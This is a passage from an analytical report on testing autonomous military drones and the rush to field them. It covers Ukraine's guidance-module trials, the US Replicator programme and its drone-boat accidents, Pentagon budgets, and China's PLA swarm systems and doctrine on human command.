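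In September 2026, Ukraine's defence ministry and Brave1, a government body that supports defence technology, tested seven companies' guidance modules against moving ground targets under a single scenario. RBC-Ukraine's *Дрон сам находит и уничтожает цель* describes this as the first large-scale trial of its kind. NORDA alone had already delivered more than 50,000 modules by then. Each drone had to fly two kilometres, lock on to a moving vehicle from more than 500 metres away and hit it with the pilot's hands off the controls. Two hits in three attempts were enough to pass. Six of the seven companies passed, and the organisers recommended their modules for purchase. Military units decide for themselves when to use the automatic guidance.

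Three attempts provide very little evidence of reliability. If a module hits with probability *p* and the attempts are independent, it passes, by hitting at least twice, with probability *p*²(3 − 2*p*). A module that hits half the time has an even chance of passing, and one that hits 80 percent of the time fails about one trial in ten. The trial could screen out modules that hardly work, but it could not rank the rest, and it did not test whether they would lock on to the wrong vehicle.

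Testing in combat has an advantage over a test range, where engineers have to guess what the enemy will do. The front has camouflage, bad weather and jamming, and the Russians keep changing their methods. A fault that might have stayed hidden for years in peacetime can show up within days. The loss from delay, *d* in the earlier worked example, is also very large for a country under invasion. Fedorov told Chivers that Ukraine had to field AI-powered drones quickly and in large numbers or risk defeat. Unlike in the Osprey and Patriot cases, an official here directly links rapid fielding to a rival.

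That is a good argument for last-stretch guidance, because a person has already chosen the target and the most likely failure is a miss. It is weaker for drones that search for targets themselves, because their errors can kill people nobody chose to attack, and engineers learn about a fault only if someone notices and reports it.

The records are not well suited to finding such errors. Ukraine logged 819,737 video-confirmed drone hits in 2025, according to Military Times' *Ukraine says more than 80% of enemy targets now destroyed by drones* (2026). Units earn points for each hit and spend them on equipment. This record of success is unusually detailed, but it gives no failure rate without a count of launches, and a crew earns nothing by reporting that its drone hit the wrong car. Makers such as Schmidt's company have flight logs that could fill the gap, but have not published them. Drones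 that have cut the link to their operators most need checking, but Small Wars Journal warns that they may leave no video or operator log.

The known failures are mostly mundane. Some Molniyas did not explode. The first Bumblebees had no night cameras, and a Russian analyst who studied the design thought it coped badly with weather. No one has published totals for lost locks or wrong targets, and there is no well-documented case of one of these drones attacking its own side. Because the records are so poor, the lack of such a case is only weak evidence that it has not happened. A specialist interviewed for UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* warns that a drone flying 200 kilometres by itself could develop an error and endanger friendly troops or civilians.

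### What other armed forces have taken from the war

American interest has centred on drones that keep working under jamming. The Pentagon has proposed fitting new long-range drones with a module from the American company Vermeer, whose cameras guide Ukrainian drones by comparing the ground with stored maps. NATO has begun to deploy Merops interceptors on its eastern flank after combat trials in Ukraine. Neither the module nor the interceptors need to choose human targets.

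Gerald Mako, who wrote the Small Wars Journal article, worries that American commanders in a hard war would start leaving humans out of decisions because doing so worked, long before anyone had approved it. He also points out that procurement rules are designed for weapons that change little after the military buys them, whereas a software update can greatly expand what a drone does a week later. He wants the Pentagon to specify when humans may be left out, and Washington to push for international testing standards.

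Less is public about the PLA's conclusions. Ukrainian intelligence found many Chinese parts in the V2U, from motors to batteries. These parts are evidence that Chinese manufacturers are suppliers in the war, but they do not show how the PLA intends to test or use its own drones.

An army buying a "combat-proven" drone should ask where it was used, because software tuned to armoured vehicles in Ukrainian fields may do badly over a harbour or a jungle. Ukrainian crews can also message the maker and download a fix. A foreign army that stores the drone for three years would have software designed to beat three-year-old jammers, without the constant fixes that made it work in Ukraine.

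## The American drone programme aimed at China

The United States is buying drones for a war with China that may never happen. Unlike a Ukrainian unit, which can test a new drone in combat within days, it has to look for faults in exercises and guess how long it has to fix them. Its best-known attempt to buy drones quickly was Replicator, which Kathleen Hicks, then deputy defence secretary, announced on 28 August 2023.

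Replicator was supposed to give American forces several thousand autonomous systems for air, land and sea within 18 to 24 months. The Pentagon called them "attritable", which means cheap enough to lose. China has the world's largest navy by number of ships, and the Pentagon hoped large numbers of drones would help offset such advantages. Hicks wanted China's leaders to consider the risks of aggression every day and conclude that "today is not the day", according to *The Autonomous Arsenal in Defense of Taiwan*, a study from Harvard's Belfer Center.

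Drones that can operate on their own would be useful around Taiwan because the distances are long and China would probably jam radio links and satellite navigation. But some of the systems Replicator bought were for reconnaissance rather than attack, and some needed a lot of work before they could operate autonomously at all. The Belfer study, whose chronology runs to December 2024, judged that drones able to carry out whole missions over Taiwan without human help were at least five years away, when Replicator's deadline was eight months away.

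### What arrived by August 2025

The Congressional Research Service's *DOD Replicator Initiative* (2026), citing one former defence official, reports that the Pentagon had fielded hundreds of drones by the deadline. T.S. Allen, who had run the first phase of Replicator, said publicly that his team had supplied "hundreds of drones to warfighters" and had "thousands more on contract" when he left in the summer of 2025. DefenseScoop's *DOD touts 'successful transition' for Replicator initiative* (2025) reports that the Pentagon would not confirm this or give its own count. The exact number is classified, according to The Washington Times (2025).

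Allen nevertheless considered the mission accomplished (Maher, 2025, *Former Replicator-1 chief says 'mission accomplished' amid mass drone fielding deadline*). Others who worked on Replicator say in its defence that it cut years off the usual buying process and created competition among drone makers. That is a reasonable defence if the drones on contract arrived within another year or so, since American weapons programmes often run much later than that. But the announced goal was to field drones, and those still on contract in August 2025 would have been of little use to a commander.

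Money also limited how many weapons the programme could buy. Hicks had asked for $1 billion over two years. One of the weapons chosen, the Switchblade 600 loitering munition, costs about $100,000, so the whole sum would have bought about 10,000 of them. An autonomous speedboat can cost a few million dollars.

### Systems bought before they were ready

The Wall Street Journal reported in September 2025 that three of the dozen or so systems the Pentagon acquired through Replicator were unfinished or existed only as a concept when officials selected them. Its unnamed sources also said that the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that ran Replicator, had not rigorously tested drones and software before buying them. The office also had orders to buy some drones with older technology.

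The programme's purchases included hundreds of small uncrewed boats from the company BlackSea. The Journal's sources said that the boats were not designed for complex, long-range missions in the Pacific and that Navy officers had pushed for them without understanding their limits. The military then kept changing the software, which added cost and delay.

The Switchblade purchase is the clearest case of the deadline leading to a worse weapon. The Switchblade had struggled in Ukraine, and an Army intelligence centre's analysis suggested that it would be vulnerable to jamming. Its maker, AeroVironment, says it has since greatly improved the weapon. But the Army declined to buy the newer models for Replicator because that would have caused delays, according to the Journal's sources. The Army already knew about the problem, so it needed to wait for the improved model rather than do more testing.

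These accounts come from people who may have been defending their own part in the programme. Some blamed the armed services for insisting on systems that were not ready, and others thought the setbacks were normal for a project trying to move fast. Hicks said Replicator was on track when she left office in January 2025.

### The drone-boat accidents

In July 2025, an autonomous boat stalled during a US Navy test off California. While officials tried to fix a software fault, a second boat rammed its side, flew over its deck and crashed back into the water. BlackSea had built one of the boats and its competitor Saronic the other. A few weeks earlier, a different BlackSea vessel had suddenly accelerated and capsized the support boat towing it. Rescuers pulled the support boat's captain from the water, and he declined medical attention. Both accounts come from a Reuters investigation that TRT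 World carried in August 2025.

A person with direct knowledge of the accidents told Reuters that a combination of software failures and human error caused both. The failures included breakdowns in communication between the boats' onboard systems and autonomy software from outside companies. In such a setup, one company's equipment runs the engine and rudder while another company's software sets the course. If communication between the two breaks down, a boat might stop or keep following an old command. Nobody has publicly explained which of these happened, or why the second boat did not avoid the first.

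The accidents may have been cases of emergent behaviour, which separate tests of each program would have missed. Stopping is usually the safest thing for a boat to do when it loses its instructions, but it can contribute to an accident if another boat is close behind.

After the collision, the Defense Innovation Unit indefinitely paused a contract worth nearly $20 million with L3Harris, which supplied autonomy software for some of the vessels. The timing suggests that officials held the software at least partly responsible, but they have not confirmed this. L3Harris said it stood behind the product's safety. The Navy and both boat makers declined to comment on the accidents.

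The Pentagon told Reuters that its drone tests were part of a "competitive and iterative approach". More failures followed at a demonstration in California that August. A BlackSea boat drifted away after its rudder failed, and a possible problem with launch tubes delayed an Anduril drone. Software on several boats misidentified objects or missed them. Some participants told the Journal that the event was still a success and that mishaps were "a feature, not a bug".

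Failures in testing can be useful, because a test that never goes wrong is probably too easy. The collision of two empty boats off California was also a cheap way to find a fault. But the Navy had already committed at least $160 million to BlackSea, which was building dozens of boats a month, so it was finding faults while buying the boats in bulk. An update can correct the software on every boat, but it can't fix a hull that is unsuited to long voyages.

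American officials often point to Ukraine's success against Russian warships, but Ukraine's sea drones are mainly remote-controlled and cost about $250,000 each. The US Navy wants boats that move in swarms without human command, which is much harder. The House Armed Services Committee drafted a bill that would restrict deliveries of uncrewed vessels until the Navy explains how it will use them, according to Defense Daily's *Appropriators Offer Skepticism On $350B Defense Reconciliation Plan*.

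### Ten days at Fort Irwin

A year after the boat accidents, the Army took new drones to Fort Irwin in California's Mojave Desert for an exercise called Project Convergence. It was separate from Replicator, but it showed how soldiers coped with small American drones in rough conditions. Between 20 and 29 July 2026, more than 8,500 soldiers took part against a resident unit that plays the enemy.

Temperatures approached 43°C. Servers overheated, and batteries ran down and would not recharge, according to a Wall Street Journal account summarised by the Azerbaijani news site Minval. Soldiers wrapped faltering antennas in T-shirts soaked in ice water. Strong winds carried drones behind rocky peaks, where they lost contact with their operators. One drone took about ten minutes to get airborne after a long wait for its battery to charge.

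The Journal reported that the drones were not fully autonomous and that AI gave their operators no help, and compared them unfavourably with Chinese drones from ten years ago. AI did much better in decision support, where it considerably sped up intelligence analysis and target selection.

DefenseScoop's *More reach, more to carry, more to learn* (2026), based on four days at the exercise, describes the drones more favourably. Some could track targets automatically, and one unit had software that let a single operator fly three at once. A lieutenant who had lost most of his armoured vehicles in the mock battle used a drone to "destroy" enemy vehicles as they passed, without exposing his soldiers. The drones flew short distances partly because they had to share the airspace with other aircraft, so not all the short flights were signs of technical trouble.

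Anduril acknowledged that its Bolt-M attack drone had overheated and said it was changing the hardware, software and operating procedures. Another maker, Teledyne, said soldiers had received very little training on its drone. The Army had barred the companies from the training area to find out how soldiers would manage without them. Their absence made it harder to tell a malfunction from an operator's mistake, but it was more realistic than having the maker's engineers stand by, as they did in the Bumblebee's combat trials in Ukraine.

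Army evaluators focused on a new command network but also collected feedback on the drones. The exercise produced a useful list of faults, but there is no public failure rate because neither news account gives the number of flights or the share that ended early.

### Which failures concern autonomy

The failures of 2024 to 2026 had quite different causes:

| Failure | Reported cause | Main type of problem |
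|---|---|---|
| Drones from several makers coordinate poorly in a Pacific exercise (2024) | Shared control software, when the drones were out of the operator's sight | Autonomy |
| One boat rams another; a towed boat accelerates (summer 2025) | Communication between onboard systems and autonomy software, plus human error | Autonomy |
| Boats misidentify or miss objects (August 2025) | Recognition software | Autonomy |
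| Boat drifts away; drone launch delayed (August 2025) | Rudder; possible fault in launch tubes | Ordinary engineering |
| Drones overheat and batteries run down (July 2026) | Desert heat | Ordinary engineering |
| Drones lose contact with operators (July 2026) | Wind, ridges and competing radio signals | Ordinary engineering |

The Fort Irwin failures are poor evidence about whether software can choose targets, because soldiers chose the targets there. The boat accidents involved navigation and control. Only the misidentification of objects was the kind of error that could lead an armed autonomous boat to attack the wrong ship, and nobody has published how often it happened or what the objects were.

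Ordinary engineering problems such as power and heat still limit autonomy. The Belfer Center notes that a drone cut off from distant data centres has to run its AI on board, and that advanced models use a lot of energy. A drone that already overheats when a soldier controls it may overheat more when it carries a more powerful computer.

Losing contact with drones could also push the Army towards more autonomy. At Fort Irwin, scouts carried an antenna uphill to regain contact, which could have given away their position. They would not have needed to do this if the drone could finish the attack alone. Ukraine moved towards autonomy for a similar reason, so the Army may want to give drones more freedom before their recognition software is good enough to justify it.

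### The $54.6 billion request

In 2025 the Pentagon moved Replicator's work to a new Defense Autonomous Warfare Group under Special Operations Command. The group received $225.9 million in fiscal year 2026. For 2027, the Pentagon asked Congress for $54.6 billion, about 242 times as much, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon officials broadly detail $55 billion drone plan under DAWG* (2026).

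This comparison exaggerates the growth in American drone spending because most of the earlier money was in other budgets. For 2026, the Pentagon requested $13.4 billion for autonomous systems and $3.1 billion for defence against drones. DefenseScoop's *DOD moves to make its largest-ever investment in drones and anti-drone weapons* (2026) puts the total for both in the 2027 request at more than $70 billion. The combined request still grew a little more than fourfold, though the categories may not match exactly.

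Much of the money would also go to things other than autonomy. The Pentagon's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) divides $53.6 billion of it as follows:

| Purpose | Billions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Buying drones and encouraging companies to build more | 16.85 |
| Defence against enemy drones | 14.40 |
| Supplying forces under attack | 13.53 |
| Getting autonomous systems to work together | 4.50 |
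| People, exercises, integration and upkeep | 4.32 |

More than a quarter of the money would pay for defence against enemy drones, and only about 8 percent for software and other work to make autonomous systems operate together. Testing has no separate budget line, although several of these categories could cover it.

Officials argue that drones now change within weeks, so the Pentagon should buy small batches and keep improving them instead of committing to one design for years. They describe the group as a "pathfinder" that tests systems alongside the companies. Buying in batches could make weapons safer by letting the military correct a fault before the next batch, but only if testers have time to find the fault and officials are willing to delay the next order.

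Olaf Hichwa, a co-founder of the drone maker Neros, welcomed the request but said the Pentagon sometimes buys whatever looks good in a demonstration, such as a swarm flying in front of generals. David Petraeus, a former CIA director, warned that the United States has no military doctrine for using autonomous formations. Both comments come from a Guardian report that the Romanian broadcaster Antena 3 summarised in April 2026. Hichwa wants the Pentagon to buy more small drones, which he sells, but his complaint fits what happened with Replicator.

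Congress has not approved anything close to $54.6 billion. The Pentagon put only $1 billion of it in its regular budget and hoped to get the other $53.6 billion through reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass spending by a simple majority. A House committee approved the $1 billion in June, according to MeriTalk's *House Panel Advances $1.1T FY 2027 Defense Spending Bill*. In November, a Senate committee's bill included an additional $3 billion for the group, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding*.

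The group seems unlikely to get the rest of the money. The Pentagon wants $350 billion through reconciliation for all its priorities, but the House budget resolution allows only $60 billion. Democrats won both chambers on 3 November and take control in January. Until 11 December, a stopgap law keeps spending at 2026 levels and prevents the Pentagon from starting new programmes or raising production rates, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026). In early December, the group therefore had roughly the previous year's budget, despite having one of the largest spending plans in the Pentagon.

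### A new command and its deadlines

On 30 September 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer. It would bring together the military's scattered drone programmes and have unusual powers to buy equipment. A team called Project Agincourt is preparing the command. Hegseth named the project after the English victory of 1415, in which longbows helped a smaller army defeat a more heavily armoured one.

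In a memo on 30 November, the project's leaders, Owen West and Max Strasiser, gave the team until 4 December to send instructions to the armed forces, until 31 December to discuss the new buying powers with Congress and until 7 January 2027 to have a proposed commander ready for the president. The command should reach "initial operational capability", meaning it can begin basic operations, by 1 October 2027 (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

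In October, West and Strasiser promised that new systems "will not be declared ready on paper" and said commanders must be able to use them in combat. Their letter, which MeriTalk quotes, says that competitions, exercises and combat will determine which systems the military buys in quantity and which it drops. It does not say when operational testing will begin. According to *Pentagon's Project Agincourt Unveils Roadmap for Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026), the letter also warns that "urgency does not excuse imprecision" but measures success by how quickly solutions to military problems are fielded.

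The promise is compatible with the deadlines, because the deadlines apply to a headquarters, not a particular weapon. The command could have a general, a staff and a budget by October 2027 without fielding any new drones. But none of the four published dates depends on a test result. Officials trying to meet them will know when a nomination is late but may have no comparable sign that a drone has entered service too soon. Measuring the speed of fielding without measuring failures would make this problem worse.

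In January 2026, the Defense Innovation Unit launched a contest for software that would let one person control many kinds of drone, which the Pentagon had struggled to find under Replicator. Companies must pass increasingly difficult rounds with live tests, and those that fail a round are eliminated. ExecutiveGov's *DOW's Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Moves Ahead* reports that the Pentagon plans to publish the results. The best performers can go straight to contracts for large-scale fielding, so whether unreliable software is fielded depends largely on how demanding the rounds are.

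According to the National Law Review, a joint task force is responsible for operational testing, training and deployment. A Senate proposal would give a similar command authority over operational tests. Troops who will have to use a drone have good reason to reject a bad one, but their superiors may be less willing to do so if the command is judged by how quickly it fields new equipment.

The president can create the command without a new law, though its commander needs Senate confirmation and its buying powers may require legislation. Support in Congress looked tenuous in early December, according to Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous*. The November memo allows for a lack of support in Congress by noting that the defence secretary can delegate powers he already has.

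### How far China set the schedules

Fear of China set Replicator's schedule more clearly than it set later schedules. Hicks named China when she announced the programme. The Autonomous Warfare Group had less than two years to deliver when it took over, and the Journal's sources linked the tight timetable to a possible war in the Pacific. American officials believed that China might be ready to seize Taiwan as early as 2027.

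The year 2027 is an estimate of when the PLA might be able to invade Taiwan, but officials sometimes treat it as a forecast of war. The Belfer study uses 2027 for planning but describes a blockade or an invasion as more likely after that year. Preparing for the earliest dangerous date makes sense if being late would be disastrous, but it leaves less time for testing than preparing for the most likely date would.

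A July 2025 memo from US Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every squad have cheap drones by the end of 2026, starting with units in the Indo-Pacific, and called for American dominance in small drones by the end of 2027. Defence Blog's *Pentagon orders rapid drone build-up* quotes the memo as saying that "adversaries", a term that covers Russia as well as China, had a head start.

By 2026, officials were talking more about Ukraine. They cited it in defending the budget request in April, and when Hegseth announced the new command, he said Ukraine's lesson was the need to adapt quickly. He gave the command a year to begin work but did not publicly tie the October 2027 date to an attack on Taiwan. The urgency may still be due to China, but it may also be due to the war in Ukraine or the administration's wish to finish a reform while in office.

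### Whether the schedules shortened testing

The best evidence that haste reduced testing is the Journal's report that the Defense Innovation Unit bought systems without rigorous trials, under a programme with a fixed two-year deadline. The Army's choice of older Switchblades shows that the deadline also discouraged it from waiting for a better weapon. Hegseth's orders of July 2025 then gave weapons boards 30 days to decide on requests to arm drones and gave officials a week to certify batteries. He wrote that "our major risk is risk-avoidance", according to Fox News' *Hegseth tears up red tape, orders Pentagon to begin drone surge*. The shorter time limits can do harm if reviewers needed the time for tests, but not if the old delays were paperwork.

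The evidence on Replicator is weaker than that on the Osprey, where auditors could count the tests that managers had cut. No such record of Replicator's test plans is public, and several of its problems had other causes. Navy officers misunderstood what they were buying, and repeatedly changing a boat's software would cause trouble on any timetable. Still, Replicator fits the race argument better than the Osprey or the Patriot does, since officials named a rival, set a deadline in response and bought some systems before they were ready.

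Buying an untested weapon is also different from using one. While there is no war, the loss from waiting, *d* in the earlier worked example, is small, and a boat with a known fault can stay in harbour. If war came, *d* would rise sharply, and commanders would probably use whatever weapons they had. Early purchases are therefore much less dangerous if the Pentagon keeps testing after the boats arrive and is prepared to withdraw the ones that fail.

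The argument that the two countries are in a race also depends on China responding to the American programme. The Belfer Center expected Replicator to fuel the security dilemma by leading China to build more drones and more counter-drone weapons. It warned that a contest over numbers could favour China, which has the larger commercial drone industry and lower production costs.

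## China's military and its autonomous systems

Chinese factories can make a million or more cheap drones a year, while American ones make tens of thousands at many times the price, according to The Wall Street Journal's *China trains AI-controlled weapons with learning from hawks, coyotes*. Much less is public about how well the PLA's autonomous systems work. Most of the evidence comes from speeches, procurement notices, patents and state television, which reveal more about the PLA's goals than its current capabilities. Nouwens (2025) concluded in *AI and the PLA's New Revolution in Military Affairs* that it is impossible to measure accurately how far the PLA has built AI into its current forces.

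### Intelligentised warfare and the 2027 goal

Chinese officials divide the PLA's modernisation into three overlapping stages. Mechanisation gave it modern ships, tanks and aircraft, and "informatisation" linked them through data networks. "Intelligentisation" adds AI and uncrewed systems, so that software can help find targets, propose plans and coordinate weapons. Chinese strategists expect future wars to be fought between networks of sensors, headquarters and weapons, and to be won by the side that paralyses the other's network by striking its critical points. *China's AI Arsenal* (Bresnick, Probasco and McFaul, 2026) explains that the PLA wants AI to find those points and speed up the attack.

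Chinese terms do not correspond exactly to American ones, and a label such as "intelligentised" does not by itself establish whether a person or the weapon selects the target. In 2011 the PLA's official dictionary defined an "AI weapon" as one that uses AI to pursue, distinguish and destroy targets automatically, which is close to an autonomous weapon. But Kania (2020) points out in *“AI Weapons” in Chinese Military Innovation* that Chinese writers also call a missile "intelligentised" when software merely helps to steer it.

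On 30 July 2026, Xi Jinping told the Politburo, the Communist Party's top decision-making body, that the PLA must meet its goals for 2027, the centenary of its founding. He asked for more military use of "unmanned intelligent technologies" and for "rigorous combat-oriented test and evaluation", according to Xinhua's *Xi stresses political guidance, innovation in military modernization* (2026). Xi demanded both progress by a fixed date and thorough testing, much as the leaders of the Pentagon's Project Agincourt did in their letter that October, and neither he nor they explained which should take priority if the two conflict.

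The PLA aims to become a fully AI-enabled force by 2035, according to T2COM (2025), a US Army command. China's 2026 defence budget named intelligentisation as a priority for the first time, but the Chinese military expert Zhang Junshe told Huanqiu, a state-run news site, that work on it had only just begun. A programme manager whose swarm is not ready in 2027 can therefore cite the 2035 target, though doing so may be risky.

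### What the PLA asked companies to build

The most detailed public evidence comes from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) collected more than 9,000 AI-related requests for bids that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024 for their report *China's Military AI Wish List*. They searched procurement notices for keywords, then used a language model to identify the ones about AI and to translate the notices. The researchers read a large subset and checked the Chinese originals.

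Many requests were for decision-support systems and for software that finds and tracks targets. The PLA wanted to recognise camouflaged soldiers, identify submarines from sonar and help missiles distinguish targets from background clutter. One request was for a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. Recognition software did badly on several of these tasks in the Dutch tests on military vehicles, so the PLA at least seems to know which tasks are difficult.

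Many contracts gave the company only three to six months. Most of the budgets were small, and Probasco and colleagues think the PLA was mainly buying prototypes to find out what works, so the short deadlines may reflect testing rather than haste. This approach becomes dangerous if the PLA then orders thousands of copies without further trials, and the requests don't show whether it does.

A few requests specified how reliable a product had to be. Some called for security cameras with an "erroneous capture rate" below one in 10 million. To demonstrate such a rate with 95 percent confidence, testers would need about 30 million trials without an error. That may be feasible for a camera that compares faces with a large database, because it can make millions of comparisons quickly. Nobody could run 30 million realistic trials of a missile's target recognition in six months, except in simulation.

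The study has large gaps on autonomous weapons. It mostly leaves out robots and autonomous vehicles, which CSET plans to cover later, and the researchers found no requests for major weapons systems. Classified purchases are also missing. The notices are no longer online, so other researchers cannot easily check them. Probasco and colleagues also had no data on how well the products performed or whether the PLA adopted them. In *China's AI Arsenal*, the same three researchers write that the PLA "is delivering" on its ambitions, but a collection of requests cannot establish that.

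A companion study, CSET's *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, shows that the PLA did at least sign contracts. It covers 2,857 AI-related awards from the same two years, which went to 1,560 organisations, only 338 of which won more than one. This is consistent with many small experiments. It also means that the PLA may later have to combine software from many suppliers, and poor communication between different companies' systems contributed to the American drone-boat accidents of 2025.

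### The Swarm and Atlas launchers

China's best-known swarm system is Swarm 1, a truck that launches up to 48 small fixed-wing drones. State television said several trucks could together launch a swarm of 200, which could split up to scout, attack or deceive the enemy. Al Bayan's *200 طائرة في شبكة واحدة… الصين تفتح باب "الحرب الآلية"* describes a demonstration, supervised by the PLA's National University of Defence Technology, in which one person operated more than 200 drones. The operator gave general orders, and the drones "negotiated" among themselves over routes, spacing and tasks.

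In March 2026, state television broadcast what it called the first full demonstration of Atlas, which combines a newer launch truck called Swarm-2, a command vehicle and a support vehicle. *Drone swarm tech valued by both defense and civilian sectors* (Liang, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, quotes a Chinese military expert as saying that Atlas showed autonomous coordination and precise attacks.

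These broadcasts are reasonable evidence that the trucks can launch many drones and that the drones can fly together with very few operators. They are poor evidence of reliability, because a broadcaster can film ten attempts and show the best one. Neither Al Bayan nor Liang reports how many attempts there were, how many drones failed or whether any drone attacked the wrong object.

It is also unclear whether the swarms are autonomous weapons. An officer might pick three radars and let the drones divide the targets among themselves, or might choose only an area and let the drones look for radars there. The same trucks and drones could probably do either with different software.

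State television said that the drones kept working under deliberate jamming, even when they lost direct contact with the operator. A swarm also uses radio links between the drones. A drone that loses its operator can carry on with its last orders, but if drones lose contact with each other, two may attack the same target or collide. Justin Bradley, an American aerospace engineer, told The Wall Street Journal that drones cannot yet see well enough to know where their neighbours are, so swarms rely almost entirely on radio between them. The public accounts do not establish whether the Chinese test jammed those links, or how strongly.

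Range is another open question. Al Bayan reports that Swarm-2's drones have a top speed of 100 kilometres an hour and can fly for more than an hour. The Taiwan Strait is about 130 kilometres wide at its narrowest, so drones launched from the mainland might not reach Taiwan with much time left to search. Launching from ships would bring them closer but would expose them to salt, wind and a moving deck, which a demonstration on land would not test.

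Some of the research behind these swarms has been tested only in simulation. Engineers at Beihang University, which has close ties to the PLA, trained simulated defenders to pick out the most vulnerable attacker, as hawks do, and trained the attackers to dodge like doves. In a five-against-five test, the defenders destroyed all the attackers in 5.3 seconds. Bradley considered the work a minor advance but noted that it modelled drone flight more realistically than many similar studies. However, the simulated attackers behaved as the engineers had trained them to, which a real enemy would not.

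### Problems Chinese engineers have not solved

In September 2026, a research institute of China Electronics Technology Group Corporation (CETC), a state-owned defence company, published an unusually frank assessment of Chinese swarms. It warned that hundreds of drones flying together may look impressive without being any use in combat. Liang's account of the article gives achievements and remaining problems in five areas:

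| Area | What CETC says Chinese swarms can do | What it says remains difficult |
|---|---|---|
| Survival | Swarms of identical drones recover from losses and interference | Mixed swarms of different machines under jamming |
| Awareness | Drones combine their sensors to find and locate targets | Small targets in cluttered surroundings |
| Planning | Large swarms change formation and divide up tasks | New tactics against an enemy who adapts |
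| Execution | Swarms scout, attack and assess the damage | Coordination between air, land and sea, and between services |
| Learning | Swarms improve through repeated training | Learning by themselves during operations |

CETC builds such systems, so its admissions deserve more weight than its claims of success. But it also has a reason to emphasise unsolved problems, since they justify more research money. Even so, the list is consistent with what Bradley said about radio links and with the trouble American forces have had getting different makers' drones to work together.

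The difficulty with small targets in clutter matters most for unintended engagements, because a swarm that cannot pick out a small vehicle among other objects may attack a civilian one. Failure to coordinate with a boat may instead prevent the swarm from attacking. Software that learns during operations would create a different danger, because it could change after passing its tests. CETC presents such learning as a long-term aim, although Chinese diplomats listed it in 2018 as one of the features of the weapons whose use they wanted to ban.

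CETC also complained about duplicated projects and "hype", and called for common standards, more demonstrations and realistic drills. CSET's *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, which examined 59 Chinese journal articles from 2020 to 2022, found that many Chinese defence specialists worried that the PLA was behind the United States in fielding AI. A state that believes it is behind might take shortcuts or bide its time, as in the race model of Stafford and colleagues.

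### Reasons to hurry

Kania warned in 2020 that the PLA could rush to deploy unsafe or untested weapons to gain a technological advantage over the United States. PLA writers call the United States the "powerful adversary" and study its programmes closely. Kania thought China might have tried harder because of American announcements such as the Third Offset Strategy, a 2010s plan to use new technology against rivals like China. Such a reaction would be an example of the security dilemma.

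Bresnick and colleagues found PLA requests for large numbers of small, cheap drones, which they compare to the US Replicator program. They expect China and the United States to keep reacting to each other's experiments. The similarity is some evidence that they already do, but both militaries have also watched the war in Ukraine, and either might have wanted cheap drones regardless of what the other did.

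The PLA has not fought a war since the late 1970s, which gives it a reason to want machines that make up for inexperienced soldiers. Sunny Cheung, an analyst at the Jamestown Foundation in Washington, told The Wall Street Journal that Chinese military writers increasingly think autonomous systems could outperform people in specific tactical missions. But inexperience also makes such weapons harder to make reliable, because the PLA lacks combat recordings for training recognition software and its officers may not notice when a trial is unrealistic. ISW's *China-Taiwan Update, July 31, 2026* (2026) says the PLA has shown particular interest in Russia's drone units, but studying them will not reveal the faults in Chinese drones.

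China's leaders also distrust the PLA's officers, according to Bresnick and colleagues, and may use AI in place of the officers' judgement. This is mainly a reason to adopt decision-support systems, but a swarm could also let a trusted general direct hundreds of drones without relying on many junior officers. A Hebrew version of the Journal's article in Globes makes the similar point that swarms suit a military with centralised control.

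These motives make it plausible that China would rush, but there is no public case of the PLA cancelling tests to field an autonomous weapon sooner. The evidence on Replicator came largely from insiders who talked to American reporters, and Chinese insiders would run a much greater risk by doing the same.

### Party control and the commander's authority

The Communist Party's wish to control its army also gives it a reason to be cautious about autonomous weapons. "The barrel of the gun must always obey the party's command," Xi said in July, according to Reuters' *China's Xi urges deeper anti-graft fight in military, Xinhua reports* (2026). A party committee oversees major decisions in each PLA unit, and the commander shares responsibility with a political commissar. Kania argued that leaders who hesitate to give individual officers much freedom may be even less willing to give it to machines.

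Between July and November 2026, the PLA's official newspaper, PLA Daily, ran at least four articles in favour of letting frontline commanders act without waiting for orders, according to DroneXL's *China's PLA Studies Ukraine's Delta, but Its Officers Still Ask First* (2026). One argued that forces in recent wars had missed opportunities because they had to ask for approval level by level. It proposed that a unit's authority should widen automatically under sudden threat and narrow again afterwards, while large operations stayed under central command. The article was about delegating to people, but the same complaint about slow approval could later support delegating to software.

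PLA Daily, the Chinese military's newspaper, has so far continued to publish articles saying that people, not AI, make the decisions. Lim (2026), in *China’s Military Says AI Can’t Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, searched more than 145,000 PLA Daily articles from January 2018 to June 2026. He found 45 articles from 2018 that explicitly gave a human commander final authority over AI, or responsibility for the decision, and 153 from 2025.

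Much of that rise happened because the newspaper published more about AI in general. Articles mentioning AI or uncrewed systems increased from 967 in 2018 to 2,513 in 2025, while the share that affirmed the commander's authority rose only from 4.7 to 6.1 percent. If that share had stayed at its 2018 level, there would have been about 117 such articles in 2025, so the growth in coverage accounts for two thirds of the increase. The numbers still support Lim's main point, that enthusiasm for AI has not displaced the insistence on human command.

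Lim sorted the articles by keywords and nearby phrases, so his counts measure how often PLA Daily uses certain language, not what officers privately believe. The language does not rule out autonomous weapons, because a commander who decides to launch a swarm has made a decision even if the swarm then picks its own targets. The newspaper also discusses letting machines act within limits while commanders keep the power to intervene.

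CSET's *Machines in the Alleyways* describes work by PLA-linked researchers on lethal drone swarms for city fighting, possibly in Taiwan, with very little human oversight. Military targets are rare in a city, so most of the targets such a weapon identifies there could be false alarms. Some PLA officers had expressed serious reservations about autonomous weapons by the time of CSET's *Harnessed Lightning*, a study of PLA contracts from 2020.

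The Party's desire for control over the military is a stronger reason to avoid unpredictable weapons than to avoid autonomous weapons in general. Leaders preoccupied with obedience might welcome a drone that does exactly what headquarters orders, and might trust it more than they trust a captain. But if jamming cut the drones off from headquarters, the leaders would have to let them continue alone or give up the attack.

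### How the purges could corrupt the data

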